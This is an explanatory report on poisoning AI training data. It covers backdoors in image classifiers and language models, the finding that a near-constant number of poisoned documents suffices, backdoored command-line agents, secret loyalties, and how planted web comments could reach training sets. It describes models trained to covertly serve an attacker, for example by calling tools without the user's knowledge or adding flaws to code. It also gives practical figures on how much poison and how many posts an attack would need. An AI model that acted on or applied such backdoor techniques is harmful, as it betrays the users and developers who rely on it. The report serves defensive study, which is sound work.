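# Securing AI training data and pipelines against poisoning, and certifying models before deployment

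## What are data poisoning and backdoors?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a feature of an image or a whole situation. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it can pass ordinary tests. Researchers first demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers and have since reproduced them in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants.

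### How a language model is built

A language model goes through several stages before anyone uses it. The data, code, machines, people and steps involved make up its training pipeline.

Developers begin by collecting text, most of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; tokens are words or pieces of words.) No team of people could read that much. Some public datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each developer who uses the list downloads whatever the pages hold that day. Software then filters out spam, duplicates and other unwanted material.

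Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not behave like an assistant until it has gone through post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as model answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some of those scores come from large numbers of paid raters or users. But most post-training data is private, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

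The developer then packages the weights for use. A large model usually ships as many separate files, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry coalition that maintains a standard for recording where digital files come from. The developer either publishes those files for download or keeps them and sells access over the internet. After release, developers usually issue new versions and customers fine-tune their own, so several variants of one model can be in circulation at once.

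### A digit reader and one bright pixel

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that most later work builds on. They started with a standard neural network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (a spot that is dark in all the originals), and gave the copies false labels. In one version, they labeled every marked digit as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labeled 4. Then they retrained the network on the originals and the altered copies together.

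The retrained network misread more than 99% of marked images as the digits given by the false labels. On ordinary images its error rate was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained on clean data, so a customer who compared the two on normal digits would have found the corrupted one slightly more accurate. In this attack, the poison is the set of mislabelled copies, the trigger is the lit pixel, and the backdoor is the learned behaviour of adding one to the digit whenever that pixel is lit.

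Gu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as two conditions. First, the backdoored model must reach the customer's minimum accuracy on test images the trainer has never seen, or the customer will reject it. Second, for every input that carries the trigger, the model's output must differ from that of an honestly trained model. An accuracy test checks only the first condition. For the second, researchers use the attack success rate, which *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines as the probability that the model gives a triggered input the label the attacker chose. Customers can't measure this rate because they don't know the trigger.

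After attacking a digit reader, *BadNets* tested a more realistic task, classifying American traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. The backdoored classifiers mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker for speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a model trained only on clean data. One backdoored network was then retrained on Swedish signs, as a customer might do after downloading it for a different job. The backdoor survived the retraining, and the network scored 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% when the trigger was present. The effect was much weaker than before, but the customer would have inherited it without using any poisoned data.

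Before 2017, researchers had already used poisoning to attack spam filters and intrusion detectors, but most poisoning work at the time aimed to make a model worse overall, which its owner would probably notice. The 2017 experiments left normal performance intact. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest trainer with complete control of training, while Chen and colleagues, four months later, assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its training data and could only slip in a few images. Adding about 50 images to a set of some 600,000 face photographs gave an attack success rate above 90%. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment on language models in which 250 documents were enough.

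### Why nobody can read the fault

Programmers knew about backdoors long before machine learning. A traditional backdoor is malicious code, such as a few lines that let in anyone who types a password the attacker chose. Even if the code is well hidden, a reviewer who reads the whole program can in principle find it.

A neural network has no such line. The program that runs the model performs the same arithmetic whether or not the model has a backdoor. The difference lies entirely in the values of the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. Gu and colleagues explain that the simplest way to add a backdoor would be to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but anyone who looked at the model's structure would notice it. In their scenario, the customer also fixes the structure in advance, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector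 into the existing weights, and does so through ordinary training on poisoned data.

The backdoors left traces in both networks. In the digit reader, the researchers found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the bright pixels. In the sign reader, they found no such filters, but they did find groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. They located these neurons by comparing the network's activity on clean and marked images, which they could do because they had chosen the mark themselves. An outside examiner has only the clean images. A learned fault is therefore detectable in principle, but searching for it has little in common with code review.

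### Integrity, and attacks that resemble poisoning

Security engineers traditionally divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity means that no one has changed the data, code or model weights secretly or without authority, and a backdoor violates it. Stealing the weights breaches only confidentiality, because the model still works as before. An attack that takes the service offline harms availability.

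Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies guard against outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity. In their policy report, they ask the US government for more work on the problem. They judged how much effort goes into integrity but did not measure it.

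Poisoning is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during use, such as a web page or an email. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation without the planted text, whereas a backdoor remains in the model and can be triggered in any conversation. Vassilev and colleagues count both as integrity violations because they define the term by its result, a system that misperforms in the attacker's favour. A narrower definition of an integrity violation, as a secret change, is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what happened to a model before it arrived.

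Malicious code inside a model file is a separate problem from poisoning and backdoors. Some file formats can hold code that runs as soon as a user loads the model and attacks the computer, regardless of how the model behaves. Scanners can look for this code much as they do for other malware, but a clean scan is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues say that scanning helps with this kind of supply-chain risk but that finding a poisoned model needs new methods.

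### From sabotage to hidden loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne order an attacker's possible goals for a corrupted model roughly by sophistication. The simplest is sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Performance tests would usually expose it, and Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are unlikely until AI becomes more central to weapons and infrastructure. The next is systematic bias, such as making a model favour one government's account of events in every conversation. An evaluator can detect a constant bias by asking enough political questions, although people disagree about what neutral answers would look like. Removing the bias is harder because developers struggle to trace it to particular training text.

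Triggered backdoors are harder to catch because they can stay inactive during evaluation. One of their examples is a coding model that introduces subtle security flaws only when it recognises a government codebase. They consider such backdoors feasible already, and cite a 2025 case in which a person known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that let users bypass the safety restrictions of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The attacker co-wrote the source for this case, so it deserves less weight than a controlled experiment.

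The most extreme case is a lasting hidden loyalty, where a model would work for the attacker across many situations without a fixed trigger and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne call this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but thought that models might acquire them in the near future.

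*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses a looser definition. It counts a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. This definition does not require scheming. Under it, the paper states, proof-of-concept loyalties can already be trained into models whose weights are public.

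Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user had already voiced extreme views of a certain kind. In new conversations that met this condition, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. They did so at most 2.5% of the time when the condition was missing, and at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained the same way for comparison, reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 samples, so the secret loyalty was harder to install.

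Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* offers two scales for comparing this experiment with what Banerjee and Aarne had in mind. One is how widely the behaviour activates, from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous reading of its situation. The other is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one pre-set action to its own judgement. The Qwen models are some way along the first scale, since they respond to a kind of user rather than a password. They are still near the start of the second, because they give the one type of encouragement they were trained to give. The experiment shows that a narrow loyalty is practical in small models, but it does not show a model planning on its principal's behalf, which is what Banerjee and Aarne had doubts about.

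### Records and certificates

Because tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, defenders also try to keep trustworthy records of how the model was made. Four terms come up often in this work.

- **Hash:** a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. A publisher can post the hash of a dataset, and anyone who downloads the dataset can recompute the hash and compare.
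- **Digital signature:** a cryptographic mark that shows which key holder approved a file and that the file has not changed since. An attacker who swaps in a different model cannot produce a valid signature for it without the signer's secret key.
- **Provenance:** a record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. For a fine-tuned model, C2PA would have the record name both the original model and the dataset used for the fine-tuning.
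- **Attestation:** a signed statement about how someone made an artifact, such as a model or a dataset. Secure hardware sometimes produces the statement, which can then describe the machines and software that did the work.

These tools detect changes made to a file after somebody hashes or signs it. If the web pages were already poisoned when the developer collected them, the dataset's hash will still match and its signature will still be valid.

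A deployer, an organisation that puts a model to use, is often in the position of the customer in *BadNets*. It did not watch the training and may not be allowed to see the data. It can test the model on its own examples, but a backdoored model is designed to pass that test. Deployers therefore have reason to want a security certificate, which is a third party's signed statement that a model or its developer met stated security requirements when examined. The examiner may have had access that the deployer will never get, to the weights, the training records or the people who ran the training. How useful the certificate is depends on its requirements. A developer could follow every rule about who may enter its systems and still train on a poisoned web page. A certificate issued for one set of weights also does not cover a version fine-tuned later.

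## How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set makes the attack easier, because the number stays the same while there are more places to hide them. Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data instead. By that measure, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 long documents.

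In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which view is right. They ran the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or the AI company Anthropic.

### Seventy-two models

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the 2022 model whose developers worked it out. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They repeated each training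 run three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that level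 the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents in these runs averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest run. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller in the largest run, but the result was nearly the same.

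### Why more clean text did not help

When a developer moves to a larger model, the extra clean text might dilute the poison, but the larger model also learns more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects. At a fixed model size, four times as much clean text made little difference, so dilution alone seems to have a weak effect.

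Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second set of experiments. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, and resumed training from the halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates.

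The reason may lie in how the training program adjusts the weights, which it does once per batch of text. A batch containing a poisoned document moves the weights a little toward the attacker's association. Clean batches probably do little to move them back, because they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must go through a certain number of these poisoned updates before it learns the behaviour. This fits their finding that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when they packed many into each batch. If they are right, 100 documents scattered through a training run produce too few poisoned updates and 250 produce enough, in both large and small models.

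It is still a hypothesis. The team didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia also learned the language switch from just four entirely poisoned batches, which held about 4,100 samples in total.

### Dozens of examples in fine-tuning

An attacker might instead gain access to the fine-tuning data, for instance by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

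Souly and colleagues repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve they fitted to the results, the required number grows as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size. By that formula, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. They warn against extending the curve far beyond this range of dataset sizes, because many other formulas would also fit it.

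The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as the dataset grows, provided the training recipe stays the same. The number can still differ between models and recipes.

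Later fine-tuning experiments support the finding but show that the threshold can be ten times higher for one behaviour and model than for another. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a backdoor that makes an agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met the paper's criterion of 90% success, even where those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the usual measure of training progress did not predict it. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, so they are a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

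A backdoor's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned examples from a common pool, keeping their number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour fixed. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, don't search for the most damaging examples, so a developer who treats their thresholds as safety margins may underestimate an attacker who chooses examples carefully.

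### What further clean training removes

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not last until release, because the developer keeps training the model. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate declined slowly. Three models that had learned the backdoor from different mixtures all started near 100% and declined at different speeds, but the researchers drew no rule from only three cases. In one run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise, as the model soon stopped reacting to strings that resembled the trigger, which it had sometimes done right after poisoning. Poisoned text that appears early in pretraining could therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to discover by accident.

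In fine-tuning, clean data removed more of the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

The team also simulated safety training. They used German answers in place of harmful ones and fine-tuned the backdoored models to reply in English, even to German questions. Training on 2,000 such examples brought Pythia's attack success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%.

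This training directly targeted the planted behaviour, although it never included the trigger. Ordinary safety training might do the same for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since it trains the model to refuse requests for such answers. But it may contain nothing that targets other kinds of backdoor, such as one that runs an unwanted command on the user's computer. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

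### An agent that keeps its backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a poisoned model through to a finished agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The agent takes a request in plain English and replies with a command for a computer to run. The backdoor makes it reply with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

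The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Post-training used only clean data. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers. They then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

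They tested two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the computers of a chosen organisation, so the victim's own request could set off the backdoor. The backdoor responded as readily to new paths of this kind as to the paths in the poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each test prompt. In their headline figure, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of the 32 contained the attacker's command. An appendix gives the share of individual replies that contained it. The table shows both figures for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

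| Model size | File path, any of 32 replies | File path, single reply | Rare string, any of 32 replies | Rare string, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues have a good reason for using the best of 32, because an agent in daily use may meet the trigger hundreds of times and an attacker who wants to take over a machine needs only one success. But the method turns small probabilities into large ones. If every reply had the same independent chance *p* of containing the command, the probability that at least one of 32 contained it would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^32. A chance of 0.7% per reply would become 20%, and a chance of 10.9% would become more than 97%.

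The measured figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is 51.9%, far below 97%. Part of the gap comes from differences between training runs. The rest arises because the model gives the attacker's command often for some requests and rarely or never for others. Other experiments mostly count single replies, and by that measure the 4-billion-parameter model's figure is about 51%.

The averages rise steeply with model size, but individual runs varied widely for the two smaller models. The best-of-32 figure ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across three runs of the 0.6-billion model, and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion model. Only the 4-billion model was consistent, with all three runs between 87.9% and 96.7%. The results also depended on the design of the poisoned documents. The table shows results for the stronger of two designs; with the weaker one, the 4-billion model reached 3.2% on the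 file-path trigger.

Capability tests did not reveal the backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the first word of their command was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. The finished agents gave the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without the trigger, while clean models never gave it.

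### When 250 documents were too few

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% comes to roughly 500,000 documents of the size that Hu and colleagues used. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data, but ran each test only once because of the cost of computing.

For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare-string trigger, the best-of-32 success rate was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The slightly higher rate with fewer documents is probably due to chance. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked in about 7 of every 10,000 single replies. The rate was zero on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor remained. All five runs tested with 250 documents, across three model sizes, ended at 0.0%.

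This result is consistent with the earlier one. Hu and colleagues used shorter documents, about 200 tokens each against 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. Their agents also had to answer new requests with an exact command, which is harder than producing gibberish, and had to do so after three stages of clean post-training. But the result does show that 250 documents are not enough for backdoors in general. The earlier study found that number sufficient for one simple behaviour, measured before any post-training.

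The smaller runs also don't support the view that the percentage of poisoned data determines a backdoor's success. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, a rate of 0.025%. Its best-of-32 success with the rare string was 20.8%. Models of the same size averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the proportion. A single run can't show that less poison works better, but it suggests that chance and the rest of the training recipe can matter more than a large difference in the amount of poison.

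### A planted preference that faded

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relation between size and survival. Most of the paper is about whether comments posted on public websites reach training data, but a separate experiment measured how such text affects a model trained on it.

The researchers trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with a small share of passages that favoured one company or brand over a rival. The planted behaviour was a preference that needed no trigger. They measured it on held-out pairs of answers that were identical except for the swapped names. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. Clean models scored a little over 50%.

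At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining raised the score by 18.6 points in the smallest model and by 19.0 in the largest. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift (about 40%), the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 points (14%), and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 1 point. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the shift that remained after fine-tuning was between 1.5 and 4.2 points in every model and showed no steady trend with size.

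The scores before fine-tuning fit the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters. With 0.001% of the training data poisoned, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which trained on 20 times as much text and therefore 20 times as much poison. At 0.1%, where even the smallest model trained on many poisoned examples, the shift was close to 20 points at every size.

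Larger models kept more of what the attacker had planted in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but less in Graf and colleagues'. The poison rate alone can't account for this, because both teams tested 0.1%. The amount of poison may play some part. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 million poisoned tokens, while Graf and colleagues increased the amount with model size, from about 2.6 million tokens to 52 million. But that increase should have helped Graf's larger models keep the preference, and they kept less of it than the smaller ones.

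A more promising explanation is that the two behaviours differ in when they appear. A preference between two companies shows up whenever someone asks about them, and fine-tuning on general chat can shift how a model answers such questions. Clean post-training data has no examples that contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on it is unlikely to remove the backdoor response.

The two measures also behave differently during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues could detect a preference right after pretraining because they only had to compare probabilities. After that, the preference could mostly only shrink. Hu and colleagues' agents had to write out a command, and before fine-tuning they had not yet learned the format of a request and a reply. The 4-billion-parameter model's best-of-32 score was 30.2% after pretraining and rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning enabled the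 model to express something it had already learned, so the scores before and after don't measure how much of the backdoor survived.

Hu and colleagues also worked with larger models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, while the largest model Graf and colleagues used had 1.3 billion. An experiment that planted both behaviours in the same models and measured them in the same way would separate these explanations. Until then, it seems safer to expect clean post-training to weaken broad biases more than it weakens triggered actions, and to treat the effect of model size as unresolved.

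### Count, proportion and theory

Several theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain why diluting poisoned data with clean data gives so little protection. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron trained on a mixture of the two. The analysis relates the fraction of the data that is poisoned, π, to the trigger's strength, α, which is roughly how much the trigger stands out in the input. If the neuron can only reweight features it already has, the α needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can learn new features, it partly becomes a detector for the trigger, and the α needed grows only as π^(−1/4).

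If a dataset grows 20 times larger while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the poisoned fraction falls to a twentieth of its former value. The trigger must then be about 4.5 times as strong for a neuron with fixed features, but only about 2.1 times as strong for one that learns features. The paper offers this as a mechanism for why the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow. The explanation is partial because the required strength still depends on the poisoned fraction, though with a smaller exponent. The paper also leaves to future work the case of training on a finite number of examples, where the number of poisoned examples would enter the analysis.

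*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies a student model that picks up a trait from lists written by a teacher model. In a simple regression model that describes the results, the strength of the learned trait cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*), where *n* is the number of poisoned examples and *c* is a constant. If *n* equals *c*, the limit is one half, regardless of the amount of clean data. Below that limit, related clean data strengthens the trait.

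The experiments broadly match this. With 4,743 poisoned examples among 95,257 clean ones, the trait appeared at a rate of 70%. With 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean examples, the rate was 26%. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, extra clean data lowered the rate. The smallest number that worked was about one poisoned example per batch, so the number needed grows with the dataset if the batches stay the same size. The near-constant count therefore does not hold for every kind of planted behaviour. *SilentCall* found that clean data can also help an attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. Without enough of it, the model showed the planted behaviour even when the trigger was missing.

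Proportion more clearly affects the general damage that poison does to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones and defined the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. In their training runs, the damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, whereas a standard smooth analysis gives *a* = 2, which would mean that half the poison does a quarter of the damage.

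The paper attributes this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. In its simplified model, where a number *q* describes the tail, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. It is 2 − 2/*q* when examples are far more plentiful than dimensions. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about 5-fold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

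Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor worked, so their two regimes don't establish when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and when it depends on their proportion. Their result still helps explain why capability tests miss low-dose attacks. If general damage shrinks with the poisoned share while the response to a trigger depends mainly on the number of examples, then the same number of poisoned examples in a larger corpus can produce a similar backdoor with less damage for those tests to detect.

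### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

Nobody has published a test of pretraining poison on models as large as those that leading companies now sell. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' largest agent had 4 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial product, but the poison entered it only through fine-tuning, and OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning method.

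The 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example are about 42 times as many as Souly and colleagues used in their largest run. If 250 documents still worked at that size, they would make up about 0.000004% of the text, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in frontier models, because attack success rose with model size and did not appear to level off. Three model sizes are too few to support that forecast well, especially since the preference in Graf's experiment faded more in larger models.

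The pretraining experiments also taught models only simple behaviours: writing gibberish, changing language, favouring a brand or repeating a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could teach a model to adapt its behaviour, as a coding assistant would have to do to insert a different flaw into each program it edits. Lamerton and Roger found a narrow secret loyalty harder to install than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which suggests that complex behaviours need more data, although they tested only fine-tuning. Many developers now also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage, and its effect on poison is unknown.

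## Where can an attacker get into the pipeline?

If a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, the harder problem for an attacker is getting a developer to train on them. Anyone with an internet connection can plant text on the public web, but most of that text will never reach a training set. Someone who works for the developer, or who has taken over one of its computers, may be able to choose the exact training examples or replace the finished weights.

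| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Control over what the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Permission to post on other people's pages, or a website | Low, because most planted text never reaches training |
| Datasets published as lists of links | Ownership of a web domain on the list | Moderate: any content, but only at those addresses |
| Bought or contracted data | A job at the supplier, or a break-in there | High: exact post-training examples |
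| User feedback | A user account | Low: votes on answers that the model wrote |
| Synthetic data from other models | Control of the model that writes the data | Uncertain: opinions carry over better than exact triggers |
| Software packages | Power to change a package that the developer installs | Potentially complete, if the code runs on training machines |
| Model and dataset hubs | An account, or stolen credentials for someone else's | Complete over the file, none over who uses it |
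| Staff or AI agents | Permissions they already hold | Depends on the permissions, up to replacing the weights |

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Many websites let strangers add text to their pages, such as in comment sections. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of that text would end up in a training set. Because posting on real sites could have harmed the sites or their users, they simulated each step on pages already collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used.

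The HalfLife method multiplies three probabilities: that a page has a place for comments, that a planted comment remains after software converts the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the dataset's filters.

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages for traces of commenting software. The researchers then replaced real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard tool that strips menus and other clutter. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

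Filtering caused most of the loss. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages. An English-only filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the three steps kept 5.5% of the pages.

The researchers compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, and the second is a share of the finished dataset. Since the filters discarded most pages in the experiment, the comparison probably understates how far comments could reach.

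To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random. Only 3.4% of them would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times. Graf and colleagues consider even several hundred thousand attempts feasible with automated posting.

But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues. At about 50 tokens each, the comments total about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker might need to get 8,400 comments into the dataset, which would mean posting more than 200,000.

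The 3.4% also counts pages that show comments, and many of those pages would not accept a comment from a stranger. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) let people post without creating an account. An attacker could create accounts, but that takes more work and gives the site another chance to block the attacker. Sites may also have spam defences that can't be seen in a saved copy of the page. The researchers' test posts succeeded on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common commenting platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments.

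The wording of a planted comment seems to have little effect on whether its page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, and the pass rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment barely changes the result. An attacker therefore has little control over which comments get through, and a developer can't rely on a page-level quality filter to detect planted comments.

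The 0.13% estimate is for one public pipeline and may not hold for other developers, who use different crawlers and filters. The risk may be higher for languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

Anyone can also buy advertisements in bulk to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty. The server usually sends a page with an empty slot and a script, which the visitor's browser runs to hold an auction and fetch the winning ad. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running the script, so the ad is never fetched.

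Some crawlers do run these programs, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, and most of the slots filled. But 76% of the ads appeared in a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page for security reasons. Another 5.6% of the slots put text directly on the page, but that text was either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

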